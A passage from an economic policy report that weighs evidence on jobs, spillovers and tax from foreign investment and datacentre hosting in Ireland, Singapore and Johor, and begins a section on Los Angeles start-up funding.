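|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 74,934 | Not counted | 143,387 |
| 1995 | 94,899 | Not counted | 116,273 |
| 1999 | 113,000 | Not counted | 124,000 |
| 2016 | 98,709 | 104,703 | 97,696 |
| 2025 | 138,888 | 167,791 | 135,814 |

Over the first 20 years in the table, foreign-owned factories added about 1,000 jobs a year. Irish-owned factories lost more, and total manufacturing employment fell by 3%, compared with more than 20% in the European Union as a whole. Growth sped up in the late 1990s. The largest increase came between 2016 and 2025, when foreign-owned firms added a net 103,000 full-time jobs, about three-fifths of them in services.

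IDA Ireland reported that its clients employed 312,468 people in 2025, about 11% of the workforce. The hub grew, even though the agency approved many more jobs in earlier decades than were created.

Ruane and Görg also compared the number of jobs that European-owned plants in Ireland created between 1975 and 1995 with the number they cut. German plants created 16,197 jobs and cut 12,571, a net gain of 22 jobs for every 100 created. British plants cut almost twice as many jobs as they created, and other European plants also cut more than they created. Ruane and Görg concluded that the incentives seemed to have produced large gross job gains in the targeted industries but much smaller net gains. Their net figures subtract only the jobs lost in the same group of plants, so they do not account for workers whom the plants drew from other employers.

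The result probably makes the policy look worse than it was. Some of the British factories dated from before 1932 and had served the protected Irish market, so they were no longer needed once the tariffs ended. The incentives had little to do with their closing. More importantly, this part of the study left out American companies, whose employment in Ireland nearly tripled over the period, from 18,418 to 51,615. A forecaster shouldn't apply the German ratio to Irish policy as a whole.

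The same calculation with recent data, covering foreign-owned firms of every nationality, gives a better ratio. From 2016 to 2025 these firms created 250,468 full-time jobs and cut 133,733, a net gain of 47 jobs for every 100 created. But in the last three of those years the net gain was only 15 for every 100 created.

The gap matters when a government quotes a single year's job figure. In 2025 IDA Ireland's clients gained 18,249 jobs, according to the Irish Examiner's *IDA client companies commit to more than 10,400 new jobs* (2026). IDA Ireland's *Annual Report 2025* put the jobs expected from that year's new investments at 15,319. RTÉ (2025) reported that clients' total employment rose by 4,726. All three figures are correct, but only the last measures how many more people worked at these companies.

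Comparing successive annual reports can also mislead. IDA Ireland's *Annual Report 2024* gave total employment as 302,566, which is 9,902 below the 2025 figure. Since the agency reported a rise of only 4,726, it must have revised the earlier total upwards. According to the department's survey, such revisions can occur when agencies add companies to their client lists or when companies correct their returns.

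The outlook for jobs is mixed. IDA Ireland secured 190 investments in the first half of 2026, with a commitment to create 10,410 jobs (IDA Ireland, 2026). An Irish Times editorial (2026) praised the agency's results but suggested that rapid job growth might be ending. The opinion piece *Ireland's tech workers are learning the hard way* (Hayes, 2026) argued that technology job losses were accelerating and that AI would bring more.

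### Irish-owned firms

The government gradually acted on some of the criticism in the 1982 Telesis report. It became more selective about projects, encouraged foreign plants to buy from Irish suppliers and eventually set up a separate agency for Irish-owned industry. By 1999, according to The Irish Times, foreign companies were buying many more of their inputs locally, and some of their Irish suppliers had started exporting.

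It's harder to say how large these linkages are today. IDA Ireland's *Overall Performance* reports that the agency's clients spent more than €40 billion in 2024 on payroll, Irish materials and Irish services. But that total includes wages, which are not purchases from domestic firms, so it doesn't measure these linkages on its own.

Irish-owned firms are doing better than they were. Their industrial employment fell from 150,000 in 1973 to 105,000 in 1988, as competition from the rest of Europe closed firms that had grown up behind tariffs. It recovered to 124,000 by 1999. Agency-supported Irish firms now employ 205,107 people full-time across all sectors, 42% more than in 2016. Their employment has grown every year of the past decade, although the 2025 increase of 2,194 was the smallest.

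Irish-owned companies remain a minor part of the industry for which Ireland is best known. They have about a fifth of the agency-supported jobs in information, communication and computer services, slightly less than in 2016. Their share of output is far smaller. In 2019 foreign companies produced €122 billion of the sector's €128 billion, according to statistics cited in KPMG's report for the government, *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026). The output figure exaggerates the difference, because multinationals can book income in Ireland that they earn elsewhere. Even measured by jobs, though, decades of hosting the world's largest technology companies haven't given Ireland a domestic technology sector of comparable size.

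The builders are a better example for supporters of hosting. KPMG estimates that Irish-owned construction and engineering companies earned €2.1 billion in 2024 from building datacentres elsewhere in Europe, about 40% of Irish-owned firms' high-tech construction exports. Employment at agency-supported Irish-owned construction firms has more than doubled since 2016, to 22,651. These firms got repeated practice at home, where datacentre capacity grew from about 100 megawatts in 2010 to 1,543 in 2025. A country that builds one large project over five years would give its contractors much less practice. The other 60% of the exports also suggests that Irish builders had more than one source of expertise.

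### Spillovers and how long foreign plants stay

KPMG says datacentres generate "substantial spillover benefits", which it puts at €0.75 million for every €1 million of value they add directly. But that €0.75 million is the sum of the indirect and induced effects in an input-output model, which are not spillovers.

Irish-owned industry recovered after 1988, and The Irish Times observed that managers and entrepreneurs in Irish firms had often worked for multinationals. Both are consistent with spillovers from foreign investment, but the whole economy was growing in the 1990s, so we can't tell from either how much Irish firms gained from foreign plants. To identify a spillover, an economist would have to test whether Irish-owned firms improved more where they were exposed to foreign plants, after controlling for anything else that helped both the firms and the plants.

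Workers may learn little from a foreign employer that doesn't stay long. *Footloose Multinationals?* (Görg and Strobl, 2001) uses an annual government survey of nearly every known manufacturer in Ireland from 1973 to 1996, covering more than 15,000 plants. In a simple comparison, foreign plants were slightly more likely to survive than Irish ones, but they were also much larger, and large plants tend to last longer whoever owns them. After allowing for each plant's size and for growth and competition in its industry, Görg and Strobl found that foreign plants were more likely than Irish ones to close in a given year.

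Jobs lasted longer in foreign plants. On average, more than half of the jobs a foreign plant created still existed five years later, and the share was nearly ten percentage points lower in Irish plants. Foreign plants that stayed open were also more likely to restore jobs they had cut. Görg and Strobl suggest that multinationals use more advanced technology and spend more on training, so they lose more when they let people go.

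This is a good sign for the quality of the jobs, but it suggests smaller spillovers, because training reaches Irish firms mostly when workers leave. The study didn't measure what Irish-owned firms gained, so it can't supply a spillover figure for a forecast. Even a study that measured those gains would be describing factories with hundreds of workers, and a datacentre has far fewer people to train.

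### Why the growth came so late

The surge of the late 1990s came about 40 years after the first export tax relief. The Irish Times reported that Ireland received about 2.5% of American investment in the European Union in the 1980s and an average of 10% in the late 1990s. The delay makes it difficult to credit the agency alone for the surge, and there are several other possible causes.

The American boom of the 1990s would have increased the total that American companies invested in Europe, but it doesn't explain why Ireland's share of that total quadrupled. The tax rate and grants can't explain the increase in share by themselves either, since both were already in place in the 1980s. They may explain why the share started as high as 2.5%, when Ireland had only about 1% of the EU's population.

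Eoin O'Malley, an economist at Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, also attributed the recovery of Irish-owned industry to national agreements that held down pay, a better-educated population, infrastructure that the EU helped to fund, stable public finances and a more selective industrial policy. Most of these changes would have made Ireland more attractive to foreign companies too.

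I find it most plausible that low tax became much more valuable once Europe's internal barriers came down. From the late 1980s a company could serve the whole single market from one plant, so it could choose where to build based on tax and labour costs. Ruane and Görg thought that German companies had responded both to Ireland joining the European Community and to the single market. If this is right, Irish policy caused some of the growth, but I wouldn't expect the same policy to have the same effect in a country outside a large common market.

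There is little evidence on how much IDA Ireland itself added. In one survey that Ruane and Görg cite, almost 60% of foreign companies said the 10% tax rate had strongly influenced their choice of location. But companies have an interest in praising a tax break, and their answers don't separate the effect of the rate from that of the agency's promotion. Ireland's past success also makes the agency's job easier than a new agency's would be. Sixteen of the world's 20 largest technology companies now have operations in Ireland, which The Irish Times' *Why US multinationals keep choosing Ireland* (2026) described as an ideal sales pitch.

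Ireland also began to court foreign manufacturers early, in the 1950s, when most Western European governments were at best indifferent to them. By 1997 governments throughout the world were offering incentives, and Ruane and Görg thought that Ireland's had become somewhat less effective. A government that sets up an investment agency in 2026 has to compete with all those other governments.

### Tax from a few companies

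Foreign-owned companies account for a much larger share of Ireland's output than of its jobs. In 1995 they had 47% of manufacturing jobs and 77% of net output. Part of the gap is real, because foreign plants used more machinery and made more valuable products. Another part comes from transfer pricing, where a multinational sets the prices its subsidiaries charge one another so that more of its profit appears in a low-tax country.

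Foreign investment has brought Ireland a lot of tax revenue, but a small number of American groups pay a large part of the corporation tax. Reuters (2025) described the economy as reliant on the taxes and jobs of foreign multinationals. The United States accounts for 60% to 65% of IDA Ireland's new investments. A change in American tax law, or one company's decision to book its profits elsewhere, could therefore cut Ireland's revenue sharply even if no offices closed.

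Governments can't use Ireland's corporation tax receipts to forecast what a datacentre would pay. A company's Irish tax bill depends on the profit it reports in Ireland, which may come from software, patents or sales across Europe, and only partly from its datacentres. KPMG didn't estimate datacentres' effect on corporation tax.

### What the datacentres added

Most of Ireland's datacentre capacity is hyperscale, and 99% of it is in the Greater Dublin area. KPMG estimated that datacentres supported 19,472 jobs in 2024, of which 11,155 were in construction and 8,316 in operation. These totals include jobs at suppliers and jobs supported by household spending. About 3,300 people worked directly in running the datacentres, equal to a little over 1% of full-time employment at foreign-owned firms.

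That is around two jobs per megawatt, roughly double BCG's assumption for New Zealand, which counts contractors too. KPMG's figure comes from an input-output model that drew on surveys, and only five datacentre operators answered theirs, so it doesn't prove that BCG's assumption is too low. The construction jobs have been irregular. KPMG's estimate of them peaked at 26,300 in 2020, and KPMG projects none by 2030 if operators sign no further grid contracts.

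Datacentres' electricity use has grown much faster than their employment. They used 5% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 23% in 2025, according to the CSO, the national statistics office. Urban households used 18%. Total consumption rose by about 8,400 gigawatt-hours over the decade, and datacentres accounted for three-quarters of the increase.

Because the grid around Dublin couldn't keep up with demand, the energy regulator, the CRU, told grid companies in November 2021 to offer a datacentre a connection only if doing so met the needs of the system. They had to consider whether the local grid was short of capacity, whether the datacentre could generate as much power as it used, and whether it could cut its demand when asked. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, then limited new applications in the Dublin area until at least 2028. The regulator said it wasn't imposing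 a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry judged in *CRU Publishes Long Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* that the rules had amounted to one in practice.

The halt applied to new connections, and companies continued to fill the capacity they had already contracted. Datacentres' electricity use rose 91% between 2021 and 2025. A government that restricts connections only once the grid is short of capacity should therefore expect demand to keep rising for years.

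In December 2025 the regulator replaced the 2021 rules. A new datacentre must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match its maximum demand, and that plant must sell into the wholesale market. Within six years of connecting, the datacentre must also cover at least 80% of its annual use with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland. William Fry noted that datacentres below 10 megavolt-amperes (a unit of electrical capacity close to a megawatt) face lighter requirements. Grid companies must now assess each site instead of ruling out whole regions.

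It's too early to tell whether the new rules will revive construction. In July, large operators were reportedly looking elsewhere (The Irish Times, *Computing giants ‘pivoting away’ from ‘constrained’ Dublin as data centre hub*, 2026). In October, an industry lobbyist still blamed grid delays for deterring developers (The Irish Times, *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*, 2026). Demand for power is likely to grow anyway. A parliamentary committee heard in September that datacentres might use about 35% of the country's electricity by 2035 (The Irish Times, *New data centres designed for AI*, 2026).

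In a report the government commissioned to inform decisions like these, KPMG claims that datacentres in Ireland "underpin" 876,000 jobs, nearly a third of national employment. KPMG reached this number by asking 30 datacentre customers what proportion of their operations needed a datacentre within 10 to 50 kilometres, then applying the answers to six entire sectors. The total includes 201,000 jobs in health and social work.

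KPMG's figures measure how much work depends on computing, with some allowance for distance. They don't measure how many jobs Ireland would lose if the datacentres were in another country, and KPMG says they don't attribute jobs precisely. It also explains that hyperscale datacentres generally have less technical need to be near Irish users, because their owners can serve customers from other European sites. Payment systems, telecoms and emergency services have a stronger case for nearby computing, but they rely mainly on smaller datacentres, which hold about 12% of Ireland's capacity. Their needs are a good reason to host those datacentres but can't justify the other 88% of capacity.

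KPMG says that its report is not a cost-benefit analysis and that it examined costs less closely than benefits. IDA Ireland, which promotes foreign investment, was on the steering group. The report is still useful, and franker than many of its kind, because KPMG acknowledges that datacentres create few lasting jobs and asks whether other industries could make better use of the same land and power.

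### Whether datacentres brought the offices

Supporters of hosting have a stronger argument than the 3,300 direct jobs. Foreign companies that operate datacentres in Ireland employ more than 20,000 people there, most of them in other work. KPMG argues that companies are less likely to leave if their headquarters and datacentres are in the same country. If the datacentres brought or kept those other jobs, the direct count leaves out most of the benefit of hosting.

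Ireland's technology industry mostly came before its datacentres. By 1999 its computer industry was already large enough for The Irish Times to ask whether the country relied on it too heavily, but in 2010 Ireland still had only about 100 megawatts of datacentre capacity. KPMG lists the presence of major technology companies among the original reasons for building datacentres in Dublin, so the companies' offices helped to attract the datacentres.

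The datacentres may have helped keep the offices in Ireland afterwards. In KPMG's customer survey, 28 of the 30 organisations rated access to datacentres as highly important to their decisions to locate and invest in Ireland. The sample was small and excluded the companies that matter most here, those that run their own hyperscale sites. KPMG also consulted hyperscale operators and industry bodies, and concluded that having headquarters and datacentres together was "advantageous but not strictly essential".

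Recent employment is a rough test of whether datacentres bring office jobs. Full-time jobs at foreign-owned companies in information, communication and computer services in Ireland fell from about 113,200 in 2022 to 109,300 in 2025, according to the department's survey. Over the same three years, datacentres' electricity use rose by 45%. Technology companies were cutting staff in many countries at the time, and Ireland might have lost more jobs without the datacentres. Still, if extra datacentre capacity reliably brought office jobs, one would expect some sign of it in these years.

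Microsoft's choices suggest that companies can put their datacentres and regional headquarters in different countries. KPMG reports that grid constraints in Ireland have led Microsoft to direct new datacentre capacity to regions such as the Nordic countries, while it keeps a regional headquarters in Ireland.

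## Singapore: what state-led investment delivered

Like Ireland, Singapore grew by attracting foreign companies, but its government did more to prepare for them. It laid out their sites, trained many of their workers and sometimes invested alongside them. In 2019 it stopped companies from building new datacentres, so Singapore is an awkward example for a government that wants to host them.

### How the state worked

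The Economic Development Board (EDB), an agency of the trade ministry, seeks out foreign investors much as IDA Ireland does. Other state bodies supply what those investors need, including JTC Corporation, founded in 1968, which develops industrial land. Dowell counts its estate at Jurong among the cornerstones of the hub. Policy Links Unit's *Singapore's Biomedical Cluster* (2021), a University of Cambridge case study, describes a later estate, Tuas Biomedical Park. When the park opened in 1997, its 370 hectares already had roads, drains, power, water and telecoms, so a drug company could start building its plant almost immediately.

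The state also owns companies. From the 1980s Temasek, one of the state's two big investment funds, turned state enterprises into commercial companies and listed them on the stock exchange. Vertex, Temasek's venture capital arm, buys stakes in start-ups, and EDB also has an investment arm. GIC, the state's other big fund, was an early investor in the internet company Sea.

During a recession in 1986 the government concluded that poorer countries would undercut Singapore as a place for offshore factories, and it began trying to attract regional headquarters and product development as well. *Global Innovation Hotspots*, published by the United Nations' intellectual property agency, WIPO, attributes much of the country's growth to this gradual upgrading. Multinationals moved more advanced work to Singapore, while the government spent heavily on education and on-the-job training so that local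 workers could do it.

The planned research districts came later. An estate called one-north, half an hour by subway from the business district, contains Biopolis for biomedical research, Fusionopolis for engineering and digital technology, and LaunchPad for start-ups.

### Jobs: the promises are public, the results are not

In 2025 companies committed to spend S$14.2 billion on buildings and equipment in Singapore, up from S$13.5 billion in 2024, according to EDB. They expected to create 15,700 jobs over five years, down from 18,700 in the 2024 commitments. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore sees fewer jobs created even with more investments* (2026) reported that 15,700 was the lowest projection since at least 2006. EDB expects job creation to get harder. About two-thirds of the expected jobs should pay more than S$5,000 a month.

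EDB's annual review lists these figures under the heading "Actual", but they are commitments. The review doesn't report how many jobs from earlier commitments now exist, and there doesn't seem to be a public count elsewhere, so nobody outside EDB can work out a delivery ratio for Singapore. Ireland's record is easier to check because its government surveys employment in client companies every year.

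National employment figures don't show whether the committed jobs were created. Spread over five years, 15,700 jobs come to about 3,100 a year, too few to stand out in an economy that had 3.78 million jobs in 2019. Manufacturing is small enough for a rough check. Policy Links reports that manufacturing employment grew by 0.68% a year from 2000 to 2019, which works out at around 3,000 extra jobs a year. EDB's 2025 commitments alone include about 5,800 manufacturing jobs. The periods differ, and EDB's figures are gross while the employment figures are net, so this comparison doesn't measure the share of committed jobs that was delivered.

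### The biomedical programme, from target to outcome

Singapore's biomedical programme is easier to judge because the government set numerical targets and statisticians counted the results. The programme began in 2000, after the Asian financial crisis, when the government wanted to depend less on electronics. The government initially set aside US$1 billion to build Biopolis, set up research institutes and co-fund companies' research. It also recruited well-known scientists from abroad and paid for Singaporeans to study for doctorates.

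The table tracks the targets. The 2015 targets and the 2006 figures are from *Singapore's biomedical sciences landscape* (2008), which Yeoh wrote while running EDB's biomedical group. The 2004 figure is from Outsourcing-Pharma's *Singapore's pharma sector exceeds aims* (2005), and most of the rest are from Policy Links. Output means the value of goods made, before subtracting the cost of materials.

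| Target | Earlier level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S$12 billion of output by 2005 | About S$6 billion in 2000 | S$15.8 billion in 2004 |
| S$25 billion of output by 2015 | S$23 billion in 2006 | S$28 billion in 2015 |
| 15,000 manufacturing jobs by 2015 | 10,571 in 2006 | Just under 19,000 in 2015 |
| National research spending of 3% of GDP by 2010, then 3.5% by 2015 | Peak of 2.6% in 2008 | 1.9% in 2010, and close to that since |

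Singapore met every target for output and jobs, a better record than almost any announcement in Wisconsin or Northern Ireland. But the targets weren't equally demanding. The first output target was a doubling in five years. The second was S$25 billion, and by 2006 output was so close that growth of less than 1% a year would have met it. The jobs target was harder because it required 42% more workers than in 2006, and the industry beat it by about a quarter.

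It is less clear that the programme caused the early growth. Outsourcing-Pharma reported that output rose by a third in 2004, so it must have been almost S$12 billion in 2003, the year Biopolis opened. A drug plant takes years to design, build and license. Companies such as Schering-Plough, which had manufactured in Singapore since 1994, probably decided to build many of the plants producing in 2003 before the programme began. Earlier policy, including the estate at Tuas, may explain some of the growth.

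The programme can more plausibly be credited with the biologics industry, which makes drugs from living cells. Singapore had no biologics plants in 2000 and about 18 biopharmaceutical plants by 2019. In 2003 the state set up a contract manufacturer, A-Bio, which made trial batches of a vaccine for GlaxoSmithKline. GlaxoSmithKline then built a S$600 million vaccine plant in Singapore that employed 400 people. The company might have come anyway, but A-Bio gave it a cheap way to find out whether Singapore could do the work.

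The trade ministry's *Written reply to PQ on the returns of investment in biotechnology industry* (MTI, 2018) puts public spending on the programme at S$7.3 billion between 2006 and 2015. Biomedical manufacturing gained about 8,400 jobs over that period, which works out to around S$870,000 of public spending per job. This overstates the cost of each job, because the money also paid for research and hospital trials, but it is still a useful comparison for any plan that cites Biopolis as a model for creating jobs.

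Output and jobs also grew in different parts of the industry. In 2006 pharmaceuticals made up 91% of the industry's output, but makers of medical devices, such as hearing aids and heart valves, had 62% of its jobs. A forecast that assumed jobs would grow in proportion to output would therefore have been badly wrong.

Research spending was the clear failure. Companies employed 54% of researchers across the economy but only 17% of biomedical ones, so the state still pays for most of the science. Policy Links also cites a 2019 assessment by two former civil servants and a government adviser, who called the cluster "not-so-successful" compared with the petrochemical complex on Jurong Island. Policy Links disagrees, and the employment figures support its view. The industry has kept growing, and employed 26,481 people in 2023, according to GeneOnline. But electronics, the industry whose decline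 the government feared, still had almost 70,000 manufacturing jobs in 2015, more than three times as many as biomedicine.

### Domestic firms: good at growing, less good at inventing

Singapore's government put considerable resources into the technology sector from 2000. In 2012 Reuters was still reporting on the country's failure to produce many start-ups, but ten years later Singapore ranked among the world's leading locations for them.

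In *The Scale-up State*, a London School of Economics working paper, Lee, Ni and Boey (2024) studied the change by mapping policies and firms and interviewing 14 officials, investors and entrepreneurs. They found that Singapore is very good at helping digital firms expand, mostly those selling consumer services across Southeast Asia, but has produced few companies built on new research ("deep tech"). Only two of its ten most valuable digital "unicorns" (start-ups worth at least US$1 billion) had a founder born in Singapore.

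Grab, which offers rides, food delivery and payments, shows how the state did this. Anthony Tan and Tan Hooi Ling founded it in Malaysia in 2012. An investment from Vertex in 2014 and the government's offer of residency to Anthony Tan persuaded the company to move. Regulators in nearby countries were banning ride-hailing at the time, but Singapore's let Grab operate and later gave it a digital banking licence. Grab now counts as a domestic firm because it is run from Singapore, though it started elsewhere.

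Officials told Lee and colleagues that they didn't much mind where founders came from as long as Singaporeans got good jobs. That seems reasonable, but it means Singapore's record is evidence about recruiting promising firms. A government hoping that its own citizens will start companies around a new datacentre would need different evidence.

Lee and colleagues attribute Singapore's success to fundamentals, opportunity and policy, and argue that all three were necessary. The fundamentals were a skilled workforce, good infrastructure and an established position as a regional headquarters. The opportunity was the spread of cheap smartphones across Southeast Asia from about 2010. The history before 2012 gives this some support, since Singapore already had the fundamentals and an active government but few start-ups. But policy also changed in those years. They call Singapore an outlier and recommend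 studying economies that did less with the same opportunity.

More than 75% of the country's 4,500 or so technology start-ups are still in digital and internet businesses, according to EDB's *Deep tech unlocking new engines of growth for Singapore*. In biomedicine, where the state spent heavily on research, Policy Links counted 264 start-ups in 2020. About 8% of these (20) had reached at least the first large round of venture funding, compared with 5% of all start-ups. The capital raised by Singapore start-ups fell 34% in 2025, to US$4.6 billion, according to Startup SG's *Singapore Venture Funding Landscape FY2025*.

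### Spillovers: high productivity, weaker evidence of learning

Foreign companies have historically done most of Singapore's research and development, as Lee and colleagues point out, partly because the government paid them to. They also built nearly all the large biomedical plants that Policy Links lists. In 2019 biomedical manufacturing produced about S$800,000 of value added per worker, four times the manufacturing average.

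Productivity also rose across manufacturing as a whole. Value added grew by 5% a year from 2000 to 2019 and employment by 0.68%, so value added per worker grew by a little over 4% a year, part of which may be inflation. This is the best evidence that the strategy made Singapore richer, but it isn't evidence of spillovers, because the same figures would appear if foreign companies had installed better machines and local firms had learned nothing from them.

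Local firms seem to have learned less than the government hoped. WIPO's *The Rise of Singaporean Startups* concludes that established local companies had little capacity to absorb new research, which limited how much publicly funded science reached the market. However, MTI counted at least 48 local drug and biotech firms founded between 2010 and 2016, twice as many as in the whole previous decade. Some of their founders presumably trained at Biopolis or worked for multinationals, but the count doesn't show how much of the increase came from that experience and how much from grants.

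### The datacentre pause

Singapore had long been one of Asia's main locations for datacentres when it stopped allowing new ones in 2019. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore announces data center capacity allocation call* (2026) describes a market with scarce land, strict planning and environmental rules, and the second-highest construction costs in the world. The government relaxed the ban in July 2022 and has since rationed new capacity through competitions.

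The first competition allotted about 80 megawatts to four operators. EDB presented this in *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre-call* (2023) as a way to support the digital economy while keeping to the country's climate commitments. The second drew more than 20 proposals, and in August 2026 EDB and the media regulator provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia. The winners must get at least half of their power from green energy, run very efficient buildings and do research with Singapore-based partners, according to Pinsent Masons' *Singapore approves 200MW data centre capacity expansion for four operators*. The government will decide within two years whether to hold another round.

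That makes about 280 megawatts awarded in the seven years after the pause began. BCG's plan for New Zealand assumes a gigawatt in five.

### Across the strait in Johor

Much of the demand went to Johor, the Malaysian state that borders Singapore. Johor had almost no datacentre capacity in 2020, but by 2024 it had 397 megawatts, nearly 80% of Malaysia's total, according to AMRO's *Data Center Boom in Malaysia* (2026). AMRO, which monitors the economies of East and Southeast Asia, thinks that Singapore's ban helped. Johor also had cheap electricity, plenty of water, quick access to Singapore's undersea cables and generous tax allowances, and both American and Chinese companies regarded Malaysia as neutral ground. It's hard to say how much each of these mattered, but few places that hope to host datacentres border a hub that is full.

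Johor's chief minister said in 2025 that 42 approved projects worth RM164 billion would bring more than 6,000 high-quality jobs (The Sun, *Johor leads data centre investments with RM164.45 billion approved projects*). That is over 140 jobs a project, whereas AMRO says a datacentre usually has 30 to 50 permanent jobs. Some Johor projects are very large, but the total probably also includes contractors or builders. The operator AirTrunk promised just over 100 direct jobs from two datacentres, which is closer to AMRO's range, and up to 1,000 more in related businesses (The Star, *AirTrunk expands footprint*, 2026).

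Some figures are much less plausible than that. By October 2024 the Chinese operator GDS had invested over RM14.3 billion in Johor and created just over 300 jobs, or one for every RM48 million. In the same week it signed agreements with suppliers that were to bring 5,000 jobs from RM1 billion, according to The Star's *Data centre company signing with foreign firms injects RM1bil FDI into Johor* (2024). That is one job for every RM200,000. A supplier's factory employs more people per ringgit than a datacentre, but the signing of these agreements is not enough to explain a difference of around 240 times.

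Records of the jobs actually created are harder to find. Malaysiakini's *Number of data centre jobs not proportional to announced investment value* (2026) reported that Malaysia's human resources minister told parliament in October 2026 that jobs were not proportional to the investment announced, but gave no count. The trade ministry has since said that the industry had created 8,435 jobs by November 2026, according to Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion*. A member of parliament had asked for construction and operating jobs separately, but the ministry gave one national total, so the figure is not comparable with Johor's 6,000.

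The ministry gave a rule of thumb that helps to split the total into construction and permanent jobs. It expects a 200-megawatt datacentre to need 1,600 to 2,400 workers on site at any one time during construction, and 200 to 400 permanent staff afterwards. AMRO estimated that Malaysia had up to a gigawatt running at the end of 2025, which would need 1,000 to 2,000 permanent staff. Most of the 8,435 jobs are therefore probably temporary construction jobs. For Johor alone, the same rule gives 400 to 800 permanent jobs in 2024. Multiplying AMRO's 30 to 50 jobs per datacentre by Johor's 12 datacentres gives 360 to 600, so several hundred is a fair estimate.

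Datacentres did boost Johor's wider economy. Malaysia's statistics department, DOSM (2026), named them as the main driver of the state's growth in 2025, when construction grew by 26.7%. AMRO estimates that about 30% of the value added from building a datacentre stays in Malaysia, because companies import most of the equipment. The share rises to about 70% once the datacentre is running, mostly as rent and payments for electricity and water. This is close to what critics of hosting predict, but these payments are still income for a state with land and power to sell.

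### What the pause implies about the value of hosting

After hosting datacentres for years, Singapore's government chose to turn new ones away. A comparison of investment per job suggests why. Sumali (2026), in *Pelaburan pusat data RM225.97 bilion dijangka jana 4,053 pekerjaan*, reported that 27 Malaysian datacentre projects worth RM226 billion would create 4,053 jobs, which is about RM56 million (roughly S$18 million) per job. The manufacturing projects that EDB secured in 2025 need about S$2.1 million per job. Several of them will make chips and servers for AI, so Singapore's factories will share in the datacentre boom while other places supply the land and power.

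Singapore still appears to see value in hosting datacentres. *Data Centers in Ireland and Singapore* (Miller, Al‐Marri and Rigg, 2025) describes them as integral to both countries' economic strategies, and Singapore did start allowing new ones again after the pause. But it already had many datacentres, and the next one is worth less to a country than the first. The pause is good evidence that the government valued additional datacentres less than the land, power and carbon emissions they would use, unless they brought research and green energy. A country with spare land and renewable power gives up less by hosting, so it could reasonably decide differently.

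The pause doesn't seem to have hurt the rest of the hub. Official estimates that Lee and colleagues cite put the digital economy at about 13% of Singapore's GDP in 2017 and 17.3% in 2022, a period that includes almost the whole ban. The pandemic pushed business online in those years, and companies could still use Singapore's existing datacentres or those in Johor. Still, the growth suggests that a digital economy doesn't need a steady supply of new datacentres within its borders.

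### What another government could copy

The strategy worked partly because of advantages Singapore already had. The country sits on major shipping routes and was a trading port long before it had a development agency. Its position also made it a natural landing point for undersea cables. Multinationals already ran their Asian operations from the city when the smartphone boom began, and drug companies already had factories there when the biomedical programme started. Another country can't copy Singapore's location, and a government starting now would have to build the other advantages.

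The political system is also difficult to reproduce. One party has governed since independence, so agencies could follow plans for decades without expecting the next government to cancel them. Dowell regards this tight control as a drawback that comes with the model. Temasek's holdings also depend on Singapore's history, because the fund began with companies the state already owned.

Other parts are easier to copy. A government can prepare industrial sites with utilities in place, pay for scholarships, invest public money in start-ups beside private investors, or let companies test new services under relaxed rules. All of these cost money, and none is guaranteed to work. The same agencies that beat their biomedical job target missed the research target twice, and spent a decade promoting digital start-ups before many appeared. An investment agency like New Zealand's copies EDB's sales work,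 which is probably the cheapest part of the system.

Singapore could insist that datacentres use green power and form research partnerships because more than 20 bidders wanted four allocations. A government still advertising for its first large datacentre has much less bargaining power, so it would find such conditions harder to impose, even though they look like the easiest part of Singapore's approach to copy because they need only a rule and a regulator.

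## Silicon Beach: Los Angeles and Australia

"Silicon Beach" is a nickname for a strip of coastal neighbourhoods on the west side of Los Angeles and also for Australia, where start-up founders were using the name by 2009. Neither was a national plan like Singapore's. In both places, promoters adopted the label and announced hopes or forecasts before any government had a policy that could deliver them. Both have since produced very valuable technology companies, but it's hard to say whether either met its promoters' expectations.

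### Los Angeles: a label and an anchor firm

In April 2012 hundreds of people attended a town hall in the Venice neighbourhood called "The Emergence of Silicon Beach". Dozens of technology companies had already moved to the area. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Silicon Beach didn't live up to the hype*, the idea was that local engineers and founders would build their companies in Venice, Santa Monica, Playa Vista and Culver City instead of going to the San Francisco Bay Area for money. Google opened offices in Venice and later in a former aircraft hangar in Playa Vista. Facebook, now Meta, moved to Playa Vista too.

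The city's leaders had the highest hopes for Snap, which ran its messaging app Snapchat from Venice. They wanted it to be an anchor firm, a large local company whose staff leave to start others and whose early investors put their gains into new ones. When Snap sold shares to the public in 2017, Mayor Eric Garcetti called the sale a "historic multiplier" for the city's technology sector. But none of the region's major start-up investors stood to profit from the sale, so they had no gains from it to reinvest. By May 2024 the shares were worth less than at the sale, and Snap had laid off 10% of its staff.

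Start-ups in Greater Los Angeles raised $6.9 billion of venture capital in 2023, according to the data firm CB Insights. That was 73% less than in 2021, compared with a 58% fall nationally. Both falls are measured from the peak of a pandemic boom, which makes any later year look bad. The 2021 figure for Los Angeles is also uncertain. CB Insights' numbers imply about $25.6 billion, but Weber, in *5 Highlights From a Record-Smashing 2021 for SoCal Startups and VCs*, used data from the rival firm PitchBook that put all of Southern California at nearly $14 billion.

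Funding has since recovered, reaching nearly $12 billion in 2025 according to The Registry's *Los Angeles Venture Capital Funding Reaches Nearly $12B in 2025*. CB Insights ranked the region fourth in the country in 2023, behind Boston. *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026) placed it third, with 8.3% of the money raised, compared with 41.3% for the Bay Area. The region came first in consumer products and second in hardware.

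Dowd's ranking covers only start-ups that use software from Carta, and those in the Bay Area raised about $40 billion. Walker (2026), in *Bay Area Startups Raised 154 Billion in 2025 Alone*, used a broader database and found almost four times as much. The choice of database matters because a single deal can move a city up or down the table. PitchBook-NVCA (2026) found that 0.05% of American deals accounted for half the money invested in 2025.

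Artificial intelligence accounts for much of the gap with the Bay Area. Los Angeles start-ups drew about 1% of American AI funding in the first quarter of 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both in San Francisco. In one quarter a year later, Silicon Valley start-ups raised $58.9 billion of the $90.5 billion raised nationally, including $40 billion by OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venture capital funding pours into AI startups* (2025). By Dowd's figures, Austin ranked fifth in the country in 2025 with only 3.3% of AI funding.

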